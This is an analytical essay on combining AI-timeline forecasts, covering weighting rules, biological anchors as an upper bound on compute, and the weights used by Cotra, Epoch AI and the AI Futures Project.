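Giving the wide estimate a weight of about a third is never very far from the best choice, while equal weights do badly if the stated widths are right. The simple average is therefore a good starting point, but anyone who thinks the difference in width is even partly real should give the wide estimate less weight than that.

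### Pulling a forecast towards its reference class

Kahneman and Tversky proposed another way to decide how much the reference class should count, in a procedure that people usually cite from its 1979 printing. It starts with the predictability of the outcome instead of the widths of the intervals. The expert:

1. chooses a reference class;
2. estimates the average and spread of outcomes in that class;
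3. makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand;
4. estimates the correlation between predictions of this kind and the outcomes;
5. moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average.

With r for the correlation, the last step is:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and use it as a rough value for r. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. The new interval is √(1 − r²) = 0.8 times as wide as the class's interval.

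For the running example, A supplies the reference class and B's median the intuitive estimate, with both on a log scale:

| Predictability r | Corrected median | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 years | 4 to 100 |
| 0.4 | 11.5 years | 2.6 to 50 |
| 0.6 | 8.7 years | 2.4 to 32 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 years | 2.8 to 12 |

An interval as narrow as B's requires r to be 0.90. By the publisher's test, the forecaster would have to be right 95% of the time about which of two technologies at a similar stage would arrive first. I doubt anyone can do this, and people who find B's interval reasonable might change their minds if they considered the question this way.

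The correction assumes that B's median matches a raw impression and hasn't yet been adjusted for how unpredictable such things are. Five years is A's 13th percentile, so a match would mean that AI looks more imminent than 87% of the class. If B's makers have already moved their estimate towards a longer wait, correcting it again counts the reference class twice. Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

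### Choosing a weight

When several estimates measure the same quantity, the forecaster should widen each stated error to cover model error before calculating precision weights. The forecaster should then reduce the weight of any estimate that shares evidence with the others, but not below zero. A wide interval is a good reason to give an estimate less weight in this case, although usually the reduction should be smaller than the stated intervals suggest.

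For rival models in a linear pool, which suits A and B better, A's weight is the probability that B's assumptions fail, and A's width is no reason to lower it. A forecaster can estimate this probability by asking how often an 80% interval like B's would contain the truth. Call the answer c. If B's model is right, the milestone falls within its range of 2.5 to 10 years 80% of the time. If A's is right, it falls there 24% of the time. So:

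c = 0.80 × (1 − w) + 0.24 × w

w = (0.80 − c) / 0.56

| Chance that B's 80% interval contains the truth | Weight of A | Combined chance of more than 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 69% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 54% | 27% |
| 36% | 79% | 40% |

Giving A a weight of 20%, as in the earlier example, means assuming that B's interval contains the truth 69% of the time, far more often than the intervals given by the executives or the participants in the experiments did. B is a model based on data, so it may deserve more trust than a participant's guess about the Nile, but 60% seems generous enough for a forecast several years ahead. At 60%, A's weight is a little over a third.

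Some of B's misses would be near misses, such as arrival after 12 years, which a longer tail on B would cover without giving A any weight. A forecaster who has already widened B should therefore set c to the probability that the widened interval contains the truth. Otherwise the forecaster counts the same doubt about B twice, by widening B and by raising A's weight. If B's makers already gave A some weight, the forecaster should also subtract that amount from A's weight.

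Raising A's weight from a fifth to a third moves the median only about eight months later but the 90th percentile from 21 years to 39.

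## Using a wide estimate as a bound

A forecaster who averages in a wide estimate uses its whole distribution, including parts that have little support. Sometimes the forecaster trusts only one claim that follows from the estimate. For example, the evolution anchor is a poor guide to how much computation a transformative model will need, but it may still be a good reason to doubt that the model will need much more than evolution used. The forecaster can then leave the anchor out of the average and use it as a bound, to limit the probability the forecast puts above some level of computation.

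### Bounding instead of pinpointing

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's model as a way to bound timelines, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. The model assumes that developers will train one enormous system by trial and error on the hardest tasks, and he thinks AI probably won't arrive that way. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become less narrow. Unlike climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so he doesn't treat its median as the most likely date.

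He concludes from the model that computation will probably become extremely plentiful. Under Cotra's assumptions, developers could afford almost any training run they might need by 2060 and could match all the computation in the history of animal life by 2100. They would also have had decades to solve the other problems.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
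| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 to 90% |

These ranges involve a lot of judgment. Karnofsky would normally translate "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" into 60% or 65%, but he lowered his figure for 2060 to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

The 50% ceiling on the probability of arrival by 2036 has held up worst. It excludes Estimate B, which gives a 90% chance of arrival within ten years, and the median of about 2030 that Alexander describes as current opinion. Karnofsky based the ceiling on how many uncertain things would have to go right within 15 years, not on an upper bound on computation, which gives no reason to rule out early dates.

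### How Cotra reached 10^41 operations

Cotra multiplied three rough figures:

- Time since the first neurons: about 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds.
- Animals alive at any moment: about 10^21. Estimates for nematodes, a group of tiny worms, run from 10^20 to 10^22.
- Operations per animal per second: about 10^4. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses.

The product is 10^41. This figure treats every animal as a nematode, but accounting for larger brains doesn't change the total much. All living humans together perform about 7 × 10^24 operations a second, compared with 10^25 for the nematodes, and there have been this many humans only very recently.

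She centred the anchor's distribution on 10^41, with a longer tail towards lower amounts. She kept the centre there partly to make up for what she had left out, such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of animals with very few neurons.

Cotra's 90% is the probability that the evolution anchor "or something cheaper" would work with 2020 algorithms. This claim is slightly weaker than a 90% chance that 10^41 operations would be enough, because about half of the anchor's own distribution lies above 10^41. Counting only half of the anchor's 10% weight gives roughly 85%. Cotra also thought someone could defend a 25% chance that the requirement lies beyond the anchor, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

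She gave two main reasons for this confidence. First, training AlphaStar took less computation than evolution performed in one second, yet AlphaStar learned to do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals could. Second, evolution was wasteful, because the number of animals depended on how many a habitat could feed and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. A designer could run a smaller search with less noisy tests.

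*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects criticisms of the anchor, including one from Hobbhahn, who would cut its weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. That makes sense if the anchor is an estimate of how much compute AI will need. But the same inefficiency supports using the anchor as an upper bound, since a designer with better methods is more likely to succeed with the amount of compute evolution used.

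### Rescaling a forecast to fit the bound

Suppose a forecast puts probability p beyond some level, and the bound allows at most b. If p is larger than b, the forecaster multiplies:

- every probability below the level by (1 − b) / (1 − p)
- every probability beyond the level by b / p

For example, a bell curve for the required computation, centred on 10^37 with an 80% interval from 10^27 to 10^47, puts 30% of the probability beyond 10^41. If the bound allows only 10% there, the forecaster multiplies the part below 10^41 by 90/70 and the part above it by 10/30. The two parts then hold 90% and 10%, and each keeps its shape. The median falls from 10^37 to about 10^35 because the probability removed from the upper part moves to the lower part.

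Keeping the shapes is right only if the bound gives no information about where the requirement lies within each part. Cotra's truncation at the low end works the same way, with b set to zero. A forecaster who uses both should truncate first, because removing the low levels afterwards would raise the share beyond 10^41 back above 10%.

If the forecast already puts only 4% probability beyond the level, the forecaster should leave that probability alone. Raising it to 10% would mean using the bound as an estimate again. Applying the same bound a second time also changes nothing, unlike averaging in the same estimate a second time.

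The method leaves an abrupt drop in the distribution. In the example, the probability density just below 10^41 is almost four times the density just above it, which is implausible. The forecaster can smooth the drop by repeating the calculation with several levels, say from 10^39 to 10^43, and averaging the results.

### Turning the bound into a date

A bound on computation gives a bound on dates only if computation keeps growing. 10^41 is 9.3 orders of magnitude above Grok 4's effective compute if software has improved tenfold a year, and 11.9 if threefold. If those rates continue and hardware grows fivefold a year, closing the gap would take about 5.5 years in the first case and 10 in the second.

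But ten years of fivefold annual growth would make the largest training run about ten million times as large, so growth will probably slow. If effective compute only doubled each year after the first five years, the two waits would be about 8 and 25 years. If growth stopped before developers reached 10^41, the bound would never give a date.

The forecaster therefore has to multiply the probability that the level is enough by the probability that developers reach it and build the system by the date in question. If the two are independent, the probability that the system arrives after that date is at most one minus their product. The table applies this bound to Estimate A at 20 years, with a 90% chance that the level is enough.

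| Chance that developers reach and use the level within 20 years | Most that can lie beyond 20 years | A's median | A's 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 9.5 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 28% | 12 years | 64 years |
| 60% | 46% | 18 years | 94 years |
| 50% | 55% | 20 years (unchanged) | 100 years (unchanged) |

Estimate A puts 50% of its probability beyond 20 years, so the bound changes it only if the chance in the first column is above 56%. A forecaster can therefore be 90% sure that evolution's computation would be enough and still have no reason to change A. Estimate B puts only 0.5% of its probability beyond 20 years, so no row of the table would change it.

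### What the evolution estimate leaves out

Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but he objects that Cotra counted only the neurons. To work out what a neuron does, a simulation also needs whatever the animal sees and touches, just as training the Go-playing system AlphaGo required a simulated board. He thinks including this might add many orders of magnitude to the computation estimate, or almost nothing, depending on how detailed the simulated world has to be.

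The low end of that range is negligible. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, and a simulation of the atmosphere about 4 × 10^29. At the other extreme, a blogger estimated 10^60 for simulating evolution atom by atom. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligence and made little progress.

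Sempere recommended that most readers update only slightly towards later dates, by between 0.1% and 10%. That seems about right, because Cotra's hypothesis covers any training run of roughly this size, not just a rerun of evolution. If the environment would take a lot of compute to simulate, that weakens one argument for her 90% estimate but doesn't refute the hypothesis.

Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. We could only find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved, so its appearance here doesn't show that it would evolve again. Ege Erdil, whose work Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, estimated that this could add as much as six orders of magnitude to the estimate. He also argued that it might add nothing, because the important abilities all evolved within roughly the last ten million years, which doesn't look like a series of very improbable steps spread across evolutionary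 history.

Erdil also proposed a different way to calculate the total. He started from the energy that Earth receives from the sun and the theoretical minimum energy for a computation, made some rough reductions, and reached 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy efficiency of the human body, which gave an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40. Using the brain's efficiency instead gave 6 × 10^40.

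Calling their figure an "upper limit" overstates how secure it is. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. At that rate, Earth's energy over a billion years would power about 2 × 10^47 operations. The lower figures must therefore include further reductions of more than six orders of magnitude, presumably for energy that never reached a brain, and those reductions are estimates. Ahuja and Schmidt also say the method probably omits the computation needed to simulate the environment.

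The next table shows how much each of these changes would move the date when developers reach the level.

| Revision | New level | Change in the wait at 50x growth a year | Change at 2x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's limit | 2 × 10^40 | 5 months earlier | 2 years earlier |
| Erdil's energy estimate | 10^45 | 2 years later | 13 years later |
| Largest allowance for luck | 10^47 | 3.5 years later | 20 years later |
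| Simulating every atom | 10^60 | 11 years later | 63 years later |

So the choice between 10^41 and 2 × 10^40 hardly matters. An allowance for luck makes a big difference if growth is slow. At the atomic level the bound would be useless, because nobody can count on growth continuing that long.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviews his case, which he made in a fictional dialogue. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about food and electricity to see that the comparison is worthless. Yudkowsky thinks comparing amounts of computation is just as bad, and only looks better because we don't know how brains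 or future AI systems use computation. He also considers the total computation used by evolution irrelevant, because researchers who invent programs use computation so differently from natural selection.

Yudkowsky's main precedent is a 1988 prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's processing power, and hence human intelligence, by 2010. According to Alexander, processing power reached the predicted level in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra would say that Moravec ignored the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that nobody knew what that much computation would produce.

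He makes the same point about using an anchor as an upper bound, which assumes that the method works at all. He suspected that the design of GPT-3, a 2020 large language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level even if developers scaled it to the size of a brain. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which counts against his suspicion, but developers have also changed how they train them, so his exact claim is still untested.

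In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky responds that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, reached insect-like abilities at around insect-like power, and was approaching the brain's power just as it began to succeed at vision and speech. On these grounds, computation looks to him like the better measure. He also argues that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so the total computation evolution used is relevant even if it makes a bad median estimate.

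His bound also doesn't depend on developers using the method Cotra describes, because once they can afford an expensive method, somebody may succeed with it or with anything cheaper. He accepts that the anchors give people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

Karnofsky seems right about evolution, but the 20-watt example is a stronger objection to bounds in general than he allows. Engineers already use far more than 20 watts to run AI systems, so a natural quantity can easily fail as an upper bound when people are less efficient than nature. Karnofsky replies that scientists are more likely to match the brain's use of computation than its use of power, which is plausible but hard to check. The evolution anchor depends on this reply less than a brain-based anchor does. Its 10^41 FLOP is 17 orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs in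 its first 32 years, so AI training could be far less efficient than the brain and still stay under the bound.

The disagreement is partly about how quickly researchers find good algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy, whom Alexander quotes, says the bound requires researchers to always find the best algorithm for a given amount of computation soon after that amount becomes available. If they do, they will match biology with the same amount of computation or less. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that software could change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that its effect is much less predictable than hardware progress. If an unusually difficult idea is missing, developers could pass 10^41 and still have to wait for it.

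Karnofsky considers a different objection stronger than Yudkowsky's main points. A commenter on his reply argued that good training data and environments may be harder to get than computation, and that nobody knows what data would teach general intelligence. Another commenter replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could hire 2,000 trained people for five years for a tenth as much. That would help with known kinds of data, but the first commenter's worry was that researchers don't know which kind they need. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep the probability of success at 10^41 well below certainty.

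### Weak arguments that would exist anyway

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), complaining that Open Philanthropy had relied on bad timelines. A commenter defended biological anchors as the least bad method of predicting timelines, while agreeing that Cotra's dates had been too late. Another reader replied that being the best available argument isn't enough. This reader argued that if AI were going to arrive in some other year, people would have produced plenty of equally strange arguments for that year, so the existence of this one should hardly change anyone's mind.

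Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival in a particular decade. By Bayes' rule, if the argument is 1.2 times as likely to appear when that decade is right as when it is wrong, the chance rises only to 12%. If it is five times as likely, the chance rises to 36%.

The first commenter replied that someone with only vague opinions may reasonably change them a lot in response to even a wild argument, provided it has some connection with reality. The two positions are compatible, because such a connection would make an argument more likely to appear when its conclusion is true. The two commenters disagree about whether Cotra's argument has this connection.

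Yudkowsky doubted Cotra's 2020 estimate partly because its median was about thirty years away, which fits Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict AI about thirty years ahead. Past forecasts fit the rule only loosely. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to them, it did not match the rule well until he removed every prediction later than 2100, a step he called arbitrary.

This criticism damages a date more than a bound. Cotra could have reached a different median by choosing different weights and growth rates, but 10^41 is based on estimates about worms, neurons and geological time, and would have been about the same in 1990. The criticism applies more strongly to the claim that this much computation would be enough, because people could have made that claim whether or not it was true. The claim is supported by evidence that AI systems learn animal-like skills with far less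 computation than evolution used, and that evidence could have turned out differently.

### When the bound matters

The evolution bound mainly constrains forecasts that are very wide or very late. A forecast centred on 10^34 operations with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude puts only 1% beyond 10^41, so it already meets a 10% limit. The bound is useful there only as a check on any long tail the forecaster later adds. It has more effect on someone who thinks there may be no amount of computation that is enough, but that person probably also rejects the 90% probability that 10^41 is enough, and repeating the worm calculation won't settle the disagreement.

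The bound could be wrong in two ways. Evolution may have used more computation than Cotra estimated, an error that better biology could reveal now, without any evidence from AI. Or the estimated amount may not be enough, in which case the first sign would be that the largest systems improve less and less as developers add computation.

Failures at the lower anchors would weaken the bound. Cotra gave 80% to anchors cheaper than evolution, 10% to evolution and 10% to everything beyond. Suppose developers exhaust all the cheaper anchors, with enough time to try at each level, and still have no transformative model. The remaining 20% is split evenly, so the probability of needing more than the evolution anchor rises from 10% to 50%. A forecaster who kept it at 10% would be ignoring the failures. The bound is therefore strongest while developers are far from 10^41, and deserves less confidence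 as they approach that level without success.

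## How published forecasts set their weights

Forecasters who publish combined timelines usually set the weights by judgment, without a formula. Cotra, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project all did this, but their judgments were about different things.

### Cotra's seven weights

Cotra weighted six hypotheses about how much computation a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, plus the possibility that all six are too low.

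| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Training takes somewhat more computation than a human brain performs while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | between the short and medium horizons | 10% |
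| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network learns from tasks of months or years | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes about as much computation as all animal brains have performed | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than that | | 10% |

For all three horizon hypotheses, Cotra assumed a network roughly ten times as large as the brain, estimated how many learning episodes it would need, and multiplied by the length of an episode. That length is roughly how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Training on episodes a thousand times as long takes a thousand times as much computation. Cotra thought any length from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. So 65% of the weight went to a network of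 this size, and the split into 20%, 30% and 15% is a rough distribution over the episode length.

In her biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra set the weights from the top down. She first put a 90% probability on a transformative model needing no more training computation than the evolution hypothesis estimates, then 80% on it needing no more than the long-horizon hypothesis estimates. Next, she weighted the four hypotheses with lower estimates by how plausible she found each one. The long-horizon hypothesis got what remained of the 80%, and the evolution hypothesis got the 10% between the two totals.

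She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways of teaching long tasks through shorter ones. She thought these methods could plausibly cut the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, but was less confident about the five or six that the short-horizon hypothesis requires. She gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute. She doubted that anyone would quickly find a network that works like a genome, but gave that hypothesis 10% because it offered a rough guide to how much long-horizon data a model might need.

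These weights are probabilities, so they did not directly depend on the width of each hypothesis's distribution. The evolution hypothesis has a standard deviation of at least five orders of magnitude and would have received very little weight under precision weighting, but it received twice the weight of the lifetime hypothesis.

Cotra combined the seven in a linear pool, which suits weights of this kind. She had no estimate of the computation needed if none of the hypotheses is right, so she assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive this century. This capped the chance of arrival by 2100 at 90%. She forecast a 78% chance, so the assumption accounts for nearly half of the remaining 22%.

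### Removing and reweighting the anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same dates as Cotra's full mixture. This follows from Cotra's weights. The three hypotheses that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 35%, and the long-horizon, evolution and "none of these" possibilities also total 35%. If the distributions didn't overlap, the median of the whole mixture would be exactly the median of the medium-horizon anchor.

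Alexander wonders whether the averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky, and says it is still hard to tell. Cotra put equal weight on either side of the hypothesis she found most plausible, so the centre of the forecast was her own best guess about the horizon. This symmetry suggests a third explanation, that the other anchors had little chance to affect the centre.

Less balanced weights would have changed the forecast much more. Cotra could see how someone might give only about a one-third chance that the long-horizon amount of compute would be enough. Putting the other two thirds on the evolution estimate and higher amounts would raise the median compute requirement by roughly four or five orders of magnitude. At the growth rate she expected, that would delay the median arrival date by more than ten years.

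Alexander also argues that later evidence rules out the anchor based on seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are working through tasks that take hours. He thinks the anchor based on years is unlikely too, since most human projects are shorter or can be split up. Removing both anchors would again leave the centre unchanged. But his first argument confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of the episodes it learns from. Under her short-horizon hypothesis, a model might learn to plan well without practising many long tasks, so a system that trained mostly on short episodes and can now do hour-long tasks is some evidence for that hypothesis.

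Hobbhahn published three alternative sets of weights in 2022. All of them keep Cotra's 10% for "none of these".

| | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version | Hobbhahn's personal view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
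| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |

His best guess is 16 years earlier than Cotra's, but the weights explain very little of the difference. The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements still have 35% of the weight in total, because he took about as much from the genome anchor as he added to the other two. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress and a model about a thirtieth of the size, and these changes must account for nearly all of the difference. The weights do matter in the aggressive version, where the same three anchors have 57%, enough to move the median requirement well below the medium-horizon anchor.

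Hobbhahn adjusted the weights in his last column to allow for wars, pandemics and anything else the model left out. He told readers to ignore the individual weights and look only at the resulting distribution. The adjusted weights are no longer probabilities that the anchors are right, which makes them unsuitable for reuse in another model.

### Epoch AI's staff weights

Epoch AI divided the ten forecasts in its 2023 review into two sets. Five came from explicit models, and the other five were judgments by people or groups who had considered whatever evidence they liked. Eight staff members weighted the forecasts within each set, and Epoch averaged their weights.

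| Model | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions in economic history | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% | 21% |
| Count of past insights | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% | 88% |

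(The eight published answers for biological anchors actually average 0.52, a difference too small to matter.)

The whole brain emulation model, which forecasts when people could afford to simulate a human brain in detail, had the narrowest distribution of the five but got a weight of only 3%. This was because the staff thought current AI had little to do with emulating brains and because the model's projections of computing power had not held up.

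A linear pool also seems a poor way to use the brain emulation model. Emulation is a second route to transformative AI, so it could arrive even if the biological anchors model is right about the first. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2100 would be 1 − 0.22 × 0.12, or 97%, which is higher than either model's estimate and therefore higher than any average of them. But the routes aren't independent, and Epoch notes that success with another kind of AI would weaken the incentive to emulate brains. It suggests reading the emulation model as a possible upper bound on dates if other methods fail.

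Epoch rescaled each person's weights to sum to one, so its pool has no equivalent of Cotra's "none of these" and does not allow for the chance that all five models are wrong.

### Why Epoch used two rules

Epoch combined the models in a linear pool because each starts from different assumptions and its weight is the chance that those assumptions are right. The result was a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089.

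To weight the judgment-based forecasts, Epoch asked its staff how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. These weights measure trust in a person or group, and several forecasters may be well calibrated at once. Because each forecast was already someone's overall view, Epoch combined them using the geometric mean of odds, which it regarded as best practice in forecasting.

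| Judgment | Average weight | Median | Chance by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 2043 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 2040 | 60% |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | 0.12 | 2060 | 44% |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 2059 | 40% |
| Combined | | 2045 | 57% |

The combined median is 44 years earlier than the models' median, almost entirely because the inputs differ. Every judgment gave at least a 40% chance by 2050, whereas three of the five models gave 11% or less. The combining rule explains almost none of the gap, since a linear pool of the judgments with the same weights also gives 57% by 2050.

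Epoch was right not to pool the two groups, because they share evidence. Cotra's personal forecast is an updated version of her model, and staff who gave one a high weight tended to give the other a high weight too. Karnofsky also drew on several of the models.

Epoch warned that the models' combined forecast was sensitive to the weights and even more so to the rule. Its published probabilities make it possible to check this roughly:

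| How the five models are combined | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool, average weights | 29% | 51% |
| Linear pool, weights most favourable to biological anchors | 41% | 69% |
| Linear pool, weights least favourable to biological anchors | 16% | 33% |
| Geometric mean of odds, average weights | 24% | 51% |

(The first row differs slightly from Epoch's own 27% and 54% because Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each model before averaging.)

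At both dates, the weights matter much more than the choice between the two rules. A reader who agreed with the first extreme staff member would expect transformative AI well before 2100, while one who agreed with the second would not expect it this century.

Epoch's warning makes more sense for the distant future. Suppose the biological anchors and brain emulation models each gave a 99% probability by 2300, and the other three models each gave 40%. The linear pool would give 71%, and the geometric mean of odds would give 90%. Epoch's linear pool does not reach 90% until 3022, almost entirely because of the three models with long tails.

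The median of 2089 is sensitive to small changes for a related reason. In Epoch's pool, the cumulative probability rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2050 and 2100. After 2100 it takes more than 900 years to rise from 54% to 90%, or about 25 years for each point. Lowering the probability for 2100 by more than four points therefore moves the median into the next century, where small further changes can move it by decades.

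### AI Futures' three methods

The AI Futures Project combined methods that have much more in common. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This is an AI system that the leading AI company would value so highly for coding that it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI. The group's simulation already projected effective compute, but it needed an estimate of how much effective compute the milestone would take, and the authors now had three ways to get one:

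- **Task length** extends the trend in how long a coding task AI systems can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person.
- **Coding speed-up** extends the trend in how much faster AI makes engineers at the leading companies.
- **Revenue** extends the relationship between AI capability and the leading developer's annual revenue.

Each author's weights determined how the three methods, speed-up, revenue and task length, were mixed into a combined forecast. Speed-up got the most weight. In Kokotajlo's forecast its weight was 49.9%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog that quotes the model's website. On its own, the speed-up method gave Kokotajlo a median of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

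The AI Futures Project says it favours this method because the speed-up that would correspond to an Automated Coder is clearer than the corresponding revenue or task length, and because the speed-up trend seems closer to a steady exponential than the task-length trend. Unlike Cotra and Epoch's staff, the project gave a method more weight partly because it involved less uncertainty.

Task length was the original model's only method, and its threshold is a serious problem because nobody knows what length of task would show that AI can replace engineers, or whether any finite length would. Forecasters also disagree about how fast the trend will accelerate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the organisation that measures these task lengths, notes that one of the model's 33 parameters could move the forecast for the Automated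 Coder from 2028 to 2049. Changes in the data also move forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because the group switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added recent models.

Revenue is easier to measure than coding speed-up, but it is a less direct sign of coding ability. It has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch's capability index, about a year's progress. The authors expected this growth to slow and used a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Readers of the AI Futures Project blog objected that sales can rise through pilot projects and financing deals without any gain in capability, and that competition could hold revenue down even if capability rises quickly.

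The speed-up method also comes in a simple version with only three inputs. If engineers now work U times as fast with AI as without it, the version assumes that U − 1 doubles at a fixed interval:

months left = doubling time × log2[(threshold − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The table varies them.

| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Threshold | Months left from August 2026 |
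| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |

Raising the threshold to 32x, the median value in the full model, adds only four months, so the authors are right that this number need not be exact. The starting point matters much more. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave 4x, while a METR study of developers gave 1.04x to 1.2x. The result ranges from 13 to 44 months across those figures. The employees probably overestimate the help they get, and METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

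There is also little evidence for the doubling time. The 3.5-month estimate comes from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, after a correction for an unusually capable model. The first survey's figure is a median from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second's is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

One reader also questioned whether the threshold was as clear as the authors thought, since a tool can make a programmer many times faster and still be useless without the programmer. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over the work, so speed-up should show how close it is to doing all of it. That is plausible, but the reader suggested that the best programmers might get far beyond 32x before any manager could do without them, or that managers might start asking AI directly well before that speed-up. The threshold's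 value within the model is therefore easier to know than whether it corresponds to the milestone.

Even so, giving more weight to a narrower estimate makes more sense here than it would for Cotra's anchors. Speed-up, revenue and task length are three ways of estimating the same number, the effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so they are more like measurements than rival theories. The mixture is the more cautious choice for combining them, because it keeps the long tail of the task-length estimate, most of which precision weighting would have removed.

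### Whether the methods' agreement is evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods of estimating the date had produced "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

If the methods were independent, agreement this close would be surprising. The speed-up method's 80% interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the natural log scale. Two independent methods with errors that large would typically give waits that differ by a factor of almost three, and would fall within 25% of each other only about 11% of the time. Either the agreement was luck or the methods share most of their uncertainty.

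The structure of the model makes the second explanation more likely. Each method estimates the compute the milestone needs, but the same simulation supplies the other inputs, including how fast effective compute grows and how much AI accelerates research. An error in those inputs would move all three dates in the same direction, and the biological anchors forecast made its largest error on growth in effective compute.

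The inputs also share a source, because each author guessed the values for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simplified speed-up model's output before he set his inputs for that method.

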